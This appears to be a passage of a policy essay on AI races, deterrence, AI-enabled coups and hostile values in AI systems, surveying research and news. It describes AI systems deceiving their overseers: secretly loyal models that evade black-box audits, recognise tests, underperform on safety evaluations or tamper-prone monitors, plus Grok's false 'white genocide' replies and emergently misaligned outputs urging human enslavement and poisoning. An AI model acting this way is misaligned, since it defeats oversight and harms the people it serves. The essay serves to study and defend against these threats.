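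### Why a country that is falling behind might attack

Fear of losing a deterrent could start a war even if the fear was mistaken. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from becoming too strong, as Rendall and colleagues note. A simple condition shows when this might look worthwhile. Attack if

q × p × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival gains dominance if left alone, q is the chance that an attack prevents this, L is the loss if the rival does gain dominance, and C is the cost of attacking. Take L = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 20, which are invented numbers. If p is 0.1, the left side is 5 and waiting is better. If p is 0.6, the left side is 30 and attacking is better. The two options are equal at p = 0.4.

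These quantities are leaders' beliefs, which could be wrong. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the US had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. Leaders who believed this would set L very high.

The incentive to attack also depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly. Pruet and colleagues argue that a trailing country has little reason to attack if they arrive gradually, because it can adapt and being behind is bearable. In the example, if L were only 10, attacking wouldn't be worthwhile even at p = 0.6. If crossing some threshold suddenly gave the leader a decisive advantage, L would be large and the trailing country would have little time to respond. It might not see the threshold coming, and so never get the chance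 to attack. A government worried about this might strike early, on weak evidence.

The US and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes C enormous. If C were 1,000 instead of 20, no value of p could justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that seems as harmless as a rival's computer research. But they point out that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might take that risk again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

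A planned strike on data centres therefore seems less likely than a war that starts in some other way. China claims Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes in any crisis there. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could think they would win, even if hackers had already got into one side's systems without its knowledge. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would also leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that a weaker state might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction.

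The condition also leaves out bargaining. A leading country could lower its rival's estimates of both p and L by accepting inspections or sharing some of the benefits of AI, and it would have good reason to do so if it thought the rival might otherwise attack.

### How racing makes developers less careful

A race to build powerful AI can end in disaster even without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the standard model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

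Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0. With no enmity, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose full safety, B could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. B would do so because winning that way is worth nearly 0.8 to it, while letting A win is worth 0.5. A must therefore be less careful if it wants to win. If A lowers its safety to 0.4, B can win only by going below 0.2, and letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B. B then has nothing to gain by cutting its safety enough to win, so A wins, with a 60% chance of catastrophe.

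In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 would force A's safety down to 0.2 and raise the risk of catastrophe to 80%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, A could be completely safe.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think enmity between states could be very high. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

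More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each sets its safety to 1 divided by the number of teams. The chance of catastrophe is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Information about capabilities can increase the risk. If the teams know every team's capabilities, the average chance of catastrophe rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This is because a team that knows a rival is close behind can tell exactly how much safety it has to cut to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a little more would change the result.

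One exception is when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, Ding notes, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increase the danger if capability matters little, but reduce it if capability matters a lot. Extra teams make each one less careful, but they also make the winner more likely to be very capable, and very capable teams don't have to take as many safety risks.

The model assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but some of it makes a product better, since customers want software that does what they ask. Real teams also can't measure their own risk of catastrophe, and governments can impose rules on all the teams within their borders.

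### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

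In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they tied. But the winner, unlike the loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had announced in advance that they expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference in caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't significantly predict their choices either.

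The payoffs may help explain the first result, because they make a single unsafe move tempting whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the prize, and can expect about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When an opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 80% to 90% higher. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being behind made Unsafe more likely, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone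 relies on the results.

The game also differs from the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because a setback in the game hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Still, the game suggests that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the stated danger. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, but the models were a poor substitute for human players. They could recall the rules but often lost track of the game or miscalculated the payoffs, and some made different choices when the researchers changed only the answer format.

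### Whether AI developers are racing now

Some events in 2026 fit the model. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, say rules would help competitors get ahead, and in September President Trump played down calls for a slowdown. Anthropic expects a close race with China to push companies on both sides to release products sooner and with less testing. It had room for some caution itself in offering Mythos Preview only to selected partners, when it thought US models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

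Developers that are behind seem to be less careful. According to Anthropic, a competitor, only three of thirteen leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. When a US government testing centre used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. Pressure to catch up may be one cause, but the Chinese companies might also have fewer safety staff or face different demands from customers and regulators.

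Other evidence suggests that the two governments aren't in an all-out race. The US has repeatedly loosened export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the US were racing for world dominance. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who blames the idea of such a race almost entirely on people and companies associated with the US. Anthropic answers that China has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is preparing its army to use AI. Both could be true, since a government can want better drones and factories without racing to build superintelligence. But if enough people in Washington believe China is racing, the US may develop AI less carefully, and China may then decide it has to race too.

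### Keeping a lead

A government's remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening export controls on advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that a large lead would give American companies time for safety work and let the US negotiate with China from a stronger position.

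The racing model supports the first of these claims. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling A's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the measures that doubled the lead also raised enmity to 1, the safety level would still be 0.4. A larger American lead would also raise p for leaders in Beijing, making an attack more tempting. The strategy might therefore make an accident less likely but a war more likely, and neither model can show which effect is larger.

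In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. Ding also argues that if it takes ten years or more, the controls will have given China time to develop its own high-end chips and suppliers, which the US could no longer cut off. He doubts that China would put equally good AI to use faster than the US, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also thinks Anthropic is wrong to present a choice between a democratic future and an authoritarian one, because companies already mix technology from both countries. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

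A lead also helps with safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the US could "cash in" part of its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the current US administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly could also help someone take power within the US, and it would protect foreign populations only as long as those in charge wanted to protect them.

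### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals should deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that tried to dominate could expect others to sabotage its AI projects, beginning with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every country expected this, none would make the attempt.

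*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible. It argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. In terms of the earlier condition, q is low, C is very high and nobody knows p.

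Cyberattacks would cost less, but Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether they would work. The lower cost would also tempt countries to attack much sooner. If an attack cost 2 instead of 20 and had a 20% chance of success, it would be worth trying once p passed 0.1, compared with 0.4 before. Countries might constantly sabotage each other, and each attack would risk escalation.

### Agreeing to slow down or share safety work

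The racing model also shows what an agreement could achieve. If team A has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the race is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to team B. If both agreed that A would win with full safety, the outcome would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. But B could then cheat and win with a safety level just below 0.8, so A would need a way to check that B was keeping to the agreement. If enmity were 1, B would gain nothing from the agreement.

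Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, thinks inspectors could check a lot by tracking chips. Few companies make the advanced ones, large data centres are hard to hide, and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. If a country could account for how it had used most of its chips, it would have few left for a secret project. Penalties for cheating could include ending chip exports or even switching chips off remotely.

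Such a system would have gaps. A company can run a data centre in another country, and an outside observer can't tell from the building whether the work inside is civilian or military. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run widely available hardware will be enough to build superintelligence. Past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union violated the one on biological weapons.

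In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety, but thinks the US would get more out of them with a large lead. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if the chips turned out to be useful for checking compliance.

Rendall and colleagues put more hope in shared safety research, which can help even without a treaty limiting what each country builds. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A country could share methods for keeping AI under control in the same way, and could start publishing them without waiting for its rivals to agree.

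Sharing methods for making AI obedient is probably the least demanding of the remedies and the least likely to provoke anyone. It addresses AI that escapes control, but does little for people whose own government is the threat. Two rival governments could share these methods while each did as it liked to people at home.

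## How a small group could take control through AI

The effects of obedient AI depend heavily on who controls it. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need, allowing a few people, or even one, to take over a country, including an established democracy.

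The argument is about AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet. If it needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. With such AI, three things would make a coup easier: AI workers that obey only the head of an institution, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

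### AI workers that obey only the leader

Suppose an army hurriedly replaces some of its soldiers with robots during a stand-off with a rival power. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he insists that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

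In this example from Forethought, the head of state might ask for obedience without planning a coup. Presidents want officials to carry out their policies, and chief executives want staff who don't argue. It is also hard to say what the AI should do instead of obeying. If a president and a supreme court each accuse the other of breaking the law, somebody has to have decided in advance which side's claim the robots will act on. An army will want robots that rarely refuse orders in a war, but this would also make them well suited to a coup.

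Plotters who rely on open loyalty of this kind risk being noticed before they act. Legislators, judges and journalists are likely to look closely at who commands a robot army, and generals are cautious about weapons they don't fully trust. But an emergency could weaken this scrutiny, and the plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

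### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty avoids that scrutiny. The beneficiary could be a foreign government, but Forethought worries most about executives of AI companies. An executive whose AI workers obeyed only him could have them make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty to its successors. An army might test its new drones thoroughly and still miss a loyalty that had been built into the supplier's AI years earlier.

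*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes a sophisticated loyalty from simpler tampering that makes a model misbehave when it meets a certain phrase, as with the drones that wait for the general's signal. People can already do the simpler kind. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would work out for itself how to help its master in each new situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their circumstances to do that.

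A model can favour one person without anyone planning it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, an online summary of work on the problem, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Secret loyalties in AI models have so far been difficult to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty in small models and found that outside tests rarely caught it. Knowing the suspected beneficiary helped somewhat, and checking the training data worked better. Every kind of check has gaps, however. Training examples can look harmless individually. A model may recognise a test and behave well during it. Researchers who study a model's internal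 workings have to distinguish special treatment of a person from ordinary knowledge about them. Monitoring a model in use can limit it to small, subtle acts, but someone with enough access could tamper with the monitor too.

The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty serves a particular actor, which gives auditors somewhere to start. Few people are in a position to corrupt a leading model, so auditors can list the suspects and test the model for loyalty to each one. For example, they could ask it to assess a business deal that would enrich its maker's chief executive, then an identical deal that would enrich a stranger. If its assessments consistently differed, auditors would have reason to investigate further.

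Whistleblowers are another obstacle, but a much weaker one once AI does most of the work. Forethought accepts that it would now be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work takes many skilled people. If 100 people know about a plot and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI replaces most of those people and only three know, the chance rises to about 91%.

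AI companies are handing more of their work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once in August 2026. By November, its AI was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's systems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, at most around one in a million of all the records. Pistillo and colleagues are worried about AI escaping human control, but the same figures suggest that fewer employees would be in a position to notice if their boss were plotting to take power. Humans still set the direction of research and decide which models to release, so an executive can't yet act alone. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because companies publish such figures voluntarily and each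 chooses its own measures.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Plotters could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than everyone else, even if no army had deployed AI. They could use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign. Forethought gives several reasons to expect such a lead. Rising training costs leave fewer companies able to compete, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects to protect them from spies.

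Access could narrow inside a company as well. Companies already hold back some dangerous abilities from the public, and they might later hold them back from most employees. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the best model, and a president could demand the same, citing national security. Today, many researchers need the strongest models to do their jobs. If AI replaced those researchers, few people outside senior management might know what the newest model could do.

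Rival AI systems are the main reason such a takeover could fail. If several companies have similar models, one company's AI can find and repair the weaknesses that another's would exploit. This protection weakens as AI progress speeds up, because a lead of a few months then matters more. Rivals also can't help with systems they aren't allowed to inspect, so a second company with excellent AI may still be unaware of a secret loyalty in the army's drones.

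The three advantages also reinforce one another. Someone with far better AI could plant a loyalty that nobody else's AI could find. A secretly loyal model could in turn do its best work only for its master and perform badly on safety tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

### Generals, presidents and companies

A military coup is the most familiar way to take power by force. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robot forces would have no such loyalty unless somebody had trained it into them. Plotters could control the robots through a bad command structure, a secret loyalty, or hacking. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the systems, since they might all have the same flaws.

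AI could help with a coup even if the army had no robots. Coups often succeed because people think the plotters have already won, so they see no point in resisting. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army had joined the plot.

An elected leader can take power more slowly by removing checks on it one at a time, which political scientists call backsliding. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a president could search every opponent's taxes, permits and old contracts for a reason to prosecute, while leaving supporters alone. He could also replace civil servants with AI that follows his instructions, including in bodies such as electoral commissions that sometimes have to refuse him. If the state got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would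 depend less on ordinary taxpayers, as some oil-rich governments do.

This is probably the most likely of the three routes. It needs neither robot soldiers nor secret loyalties, and each step can look lawful or at least legally arguable. It could begin with much weaker AI than the other two. The president could start selectively prosecuting a minority he dislikes long before he had full control of the country.

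A company could also build its own armed force. Forethought imagines one that automates all its work, raises trillions of dollars and fills the country with factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the factories make swarms of small drones and attacks military and political leaders with them.

The British East India Company is a precedent for a company with an army. Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of his Bloomberg column, that it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain itself, and that they swore their oath to the company. It taxed and ruled much of India for over a century, and it raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Britain took over its land and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

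An AI company would find it harder to take control at home. The East India Company built most of its power thousands of miles from London, but an AI company's robot factories would need land, electricity and materials from a country that already has an army. Even if the company's robots doubled in number every year, the government would have years to notice. A takeover becomes more plausible if AI can invent cheap, decisive weapons within months, or if the government depends so heavily on the company that it hesitates to act.

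Foreign governments might try to stop a takeover, but they could do least in the US and China, which both have nuclear weapons. A takeover there would also matter most, because these two countries have the strongest AI. Fearon doubts that AI would let anyone conquer a nuclear power, and the same reasoning applies if a usurper controls the arsenal. Other countries could still stop selling the new regime chipmaking equipment or refuse to recognise it. That might bring down a weak regime, but one with loyal robots and a large stock of chips could hold out for a long time. It might also use its lead in AI against the countries that opposed it.

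### Companies and governments today

Neither the government nor the AI companies are clearly in charge in the US. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison leaves out military research, and much of the private investment pays for buildings and chips. Even so, the leading companies understand their models better than regulators do, and a breakthrough could therefore take the government by surprise. Segal also thinks these companies could cut a weaker state off from their models during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

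The US government can also prosecute a company or refuse to buy from it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government take control of firms' products, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*.

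Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, and he considers the stability of that arrangement a competitive advantage. The arrangement makes a takeover by a company unlikely, but it also means that companies would put up little resistance to a party leader who wanted more power for himself.

Segal advises American policymakers to build strong relations with AI companies and not to politicise them. That may well help innovation, but preventing a coup requires each side to be able to refuse the other, and a very close partnership could make that harder.

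Fear of a coup could become an excuse for one. A president could claim that a chief executive was about to become too powerful, take over the company in the name of protecting democracy, and gain the same access he had warned about. An executive could also cite the danger of a tyrannical president to reject all regulation. So it matters a lot who gains power from a safeguard. A law that lets independent auditors inspect a company, and requires them to report to courts and to legislators from every party, gives the president much less power than a law that puts the company under his office.

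### What 272 experts expected

Researchers have no record of AI-enabled coups from which to estimate how likely one is, so they have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

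The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they also take practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with measures |
|---|---|---|---|
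| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The differences in severity are tiny, so power centralisation's exact rank matters little, though it is near the top. When asked separately to pick the three risks that concerned them most, about 23.5% of the experts included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

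The 18% estimate is for a category that covers any AI-driven concentration of power or resources, including unfair sharing of the benefits, so it isn't the chance of a coup. A monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion might count as a catastrophe even if no one seized a government.

The numbers may also be too high. Experts on a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Only people who claimed relevant knowledge of a risk rated it, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Even with the extra measures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation under business as usual, but this reflects differences within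 the panel and doesn't measure how wrong the whole panel might be.

The survey is better evidence about the priorities of people who study AI risks. They rank concentration of power among the worst of those risks, and they expect ordinary measures to remove less than half of the danger.

### Making a takeover harder

Forethought wants developers to publish rules for how their models should behave, so that outsiders can object to bad ones. Under these rules, AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone bypass a company's security. Governments would promise not to use AI to benefit a political party, and no one person could command enough military AI for a coup. Publishing rules doesn't ensure that models follow them. A rule to follow the law also does little to stop an elected leader who changes the law first, or to protect a minority whose persecution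 is already legal.

A more speculative proposal is to forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then be used against an uprising, so a government would still need their consent where it matters most. This rule is also easier to understand than a general duty to obey the law, though a government could try to get round it by declaring that some group were not citizens.

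Audits could check whether a model has aims that its published rules don't mention. Outside tests have done poorly at this, so auditors would need to see the training data, the code and the inside of the model. Companies could also make it harder to plant a loyalty by dividing the work between teams and having several people approve each change. They could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. These defences have to work even against senior executives, who can usually overrule the security staff. Banerjee and Aarne consider the defences seriously underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for enough of them without government help.

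Buying military AI from several suppliers can make a coup either less or more likely. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that somebody secretly controls the whole force. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the force, the chance that at least two have a secret loyalty falls to about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 14%. Using several suppliers therefore makes a country safer only if a third of the force isn't enough for a coup, so the other two thirds must be able to step in quickly. The suppliers must also be independent. If all three designed their systems with the same company's AI, one secret loyalty could spread to the whole force.

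Shared access to strong AI would stop one group from getting too far ahead, but some abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands. Forethought therefore recommends different access rules for different abilities. AI that gives strategic advice should usually be widely available, including to opposition parties. Hacking ability should go first to people who defend important systems, and AI that does AI research should be open to a company's employees and auditors. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, without spreading the ability itself. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to defenders resembles the advice on hacking, except that the company chose who got access.

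The same reasoning counts against a single national AI project. Such a project could reduce racing between companies and make theft harder, which would lower other risks. But nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work, and whoever ran it would only need to corrupt one organisation. If a government goes ahead, Forethought recommends oversight by the legislature and the courts, and ideally by allied countries.

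A determined leader could dismantle many of these protections. They would still help if most people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. That seems plausible, though it is a guess about future leaders. Protections also last longer if removing them would hurt other powerful people.

Some of these ideas have started to appear in policy. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Its commitments include audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the companies and set a date for the outside audits. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by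 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites the White House as setting a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards.

The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems, but it was not written with coups in mind and does not name secret loyalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor could choose to look for secret loyalties, but would need the company's permission to see the training data, and the executives who can give it are among the people under suspicion.

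## How an AI system comes to have values hostile to a group

Someone who took over a country with obedient AI could order it to persecute a group, but a system can also be hostile to a group even when nobody in charge wants it to be. Hostile values are aims or weightings that lead a system to harm people because of the group they belong to. If the orthogonality thesis is right, making a system more intelligent wouldn't remove them. Hostile values can come from the system prompt, from fine-tuning, from the score a system learns to maximise, or from a state's demands on developers.

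### Hostile instructions

Users usually can't see a model's system prompt, and it can take precedence over what they ask for.

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested how much a hostile prompt affects 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the US. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, a psychological concept that has little to do with party politics despite its name. It combines submission to authority, attachment to traditional norms, and "authoritarian aggression", which means support for harming people or groups when a proper authority approves of it. Of the three, authoritarian aggression is the closest to hostile values.

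The researchers tested the models in four ways. First, they gave the models statements from 15 questionnaires designed for people and asked how strongly they agreed. Second, they had the models respond to the same statements in their own words, and counted a response as authoritarian only if three other models, one Western, one Middle Eastern and one Chinese, all judged it authoritarian. Third, they gave the models 120 invented situations, each with five possible actions. Fourth, they had the models reply to 1,000 realistic requests on political subjects, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia.

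With no special instructions, every model agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements. But on the realistic requests, only about 1% to 7.7% of replies were authoritarian, depending on the model. The multiple-choice answers had almost no correlation with the realistic replies (0.01). The answers in the models' own words had a correlation of 0.65 with them, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.91. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence of what it will write for a user.

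The judges also make mistakes, which the researchers correct with the formula

p = (p̂ − F)/(T − F)

where p̂ is the share of answers that the judges flag, T is the share of authoritarian answers that they catch, F is the share of other answers that they flag by mistake, and p is the corrected estimate. For answers in the models' own words, T was 0.38 and F was 0.03. If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimate would be 0.07/0.35, or 20%. If they flagged 12%, it would be about 26%. Small errors in the judging therefore become nearly three times as large in the result, and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

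The researchers then gave each model a system prompt telling it to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen of the 17 became more authoritarian, and most went from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them. The increase was also very large on the realistic requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to go along and became slightly less authoritarian, while YandexGPT 5 barely changed, for reasons the researchers don't know. The results show that a few sentences can reverse most models' stated politics. They don't show how readily the models would turn on a particular minority, because the study measured attitudes to authority in general, in English and in single replies.

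Something similar has happened to a public chatbot. On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began telling users of X about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that black South Africans are exterminating white people there. People noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject in answer to unrelated questions. One was a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

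xAI reversed the change and said that someone had got round its review process, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. But it had given a similar explanation for another incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out, and it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Musk himself had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", SpaceDaily noted. Someone clearly meant Grok to talk about the subject, but outsiders can't check whether that person acted alone.

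In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed this line on 8 July. The company later said that an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since developers initially train language models on unfiltered online data and the models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

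Asking Grok to be blunter was enough to make it antisemitic, even without any mention of Jews, because antisemitism was already in text that it had learned from or could read on X. xAI probably didn't intend this, and more capable models should be better at telling a request for bluntness from a request for bigotry.

Deliberate instructions are more worrying in a more capable system. A better model would have raised "white genocide" only with people it might persuade, not in a reply about a baseball podcast. xAI fixed Grok within hours because millions of people could see what was wrong and the company was embarrassed. If a secret police force gave similar instructions to a system that only its own officers used, they would be just as easy to delete, but perhaps nobody with the power to delete them would want to.

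### Fine-tuning that spreads beyond its subject

Fine-tuning stores values in a model's parameters, so deleting a line of text doesn't remove them. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it directly on hateful material. More surprisingly, training on something narrow and apparently unrelated can also make a model malicious, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can also make it express hostile values (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code that hackers could exploit, without any mention that it was insecure. The researchers then asked the model to rate its own alignment with human values and got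 40 out of 100, so they started asking it about other things. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for the Nazis, and a suggestion that a woman tired of her husband put antifreeze in his muffins.

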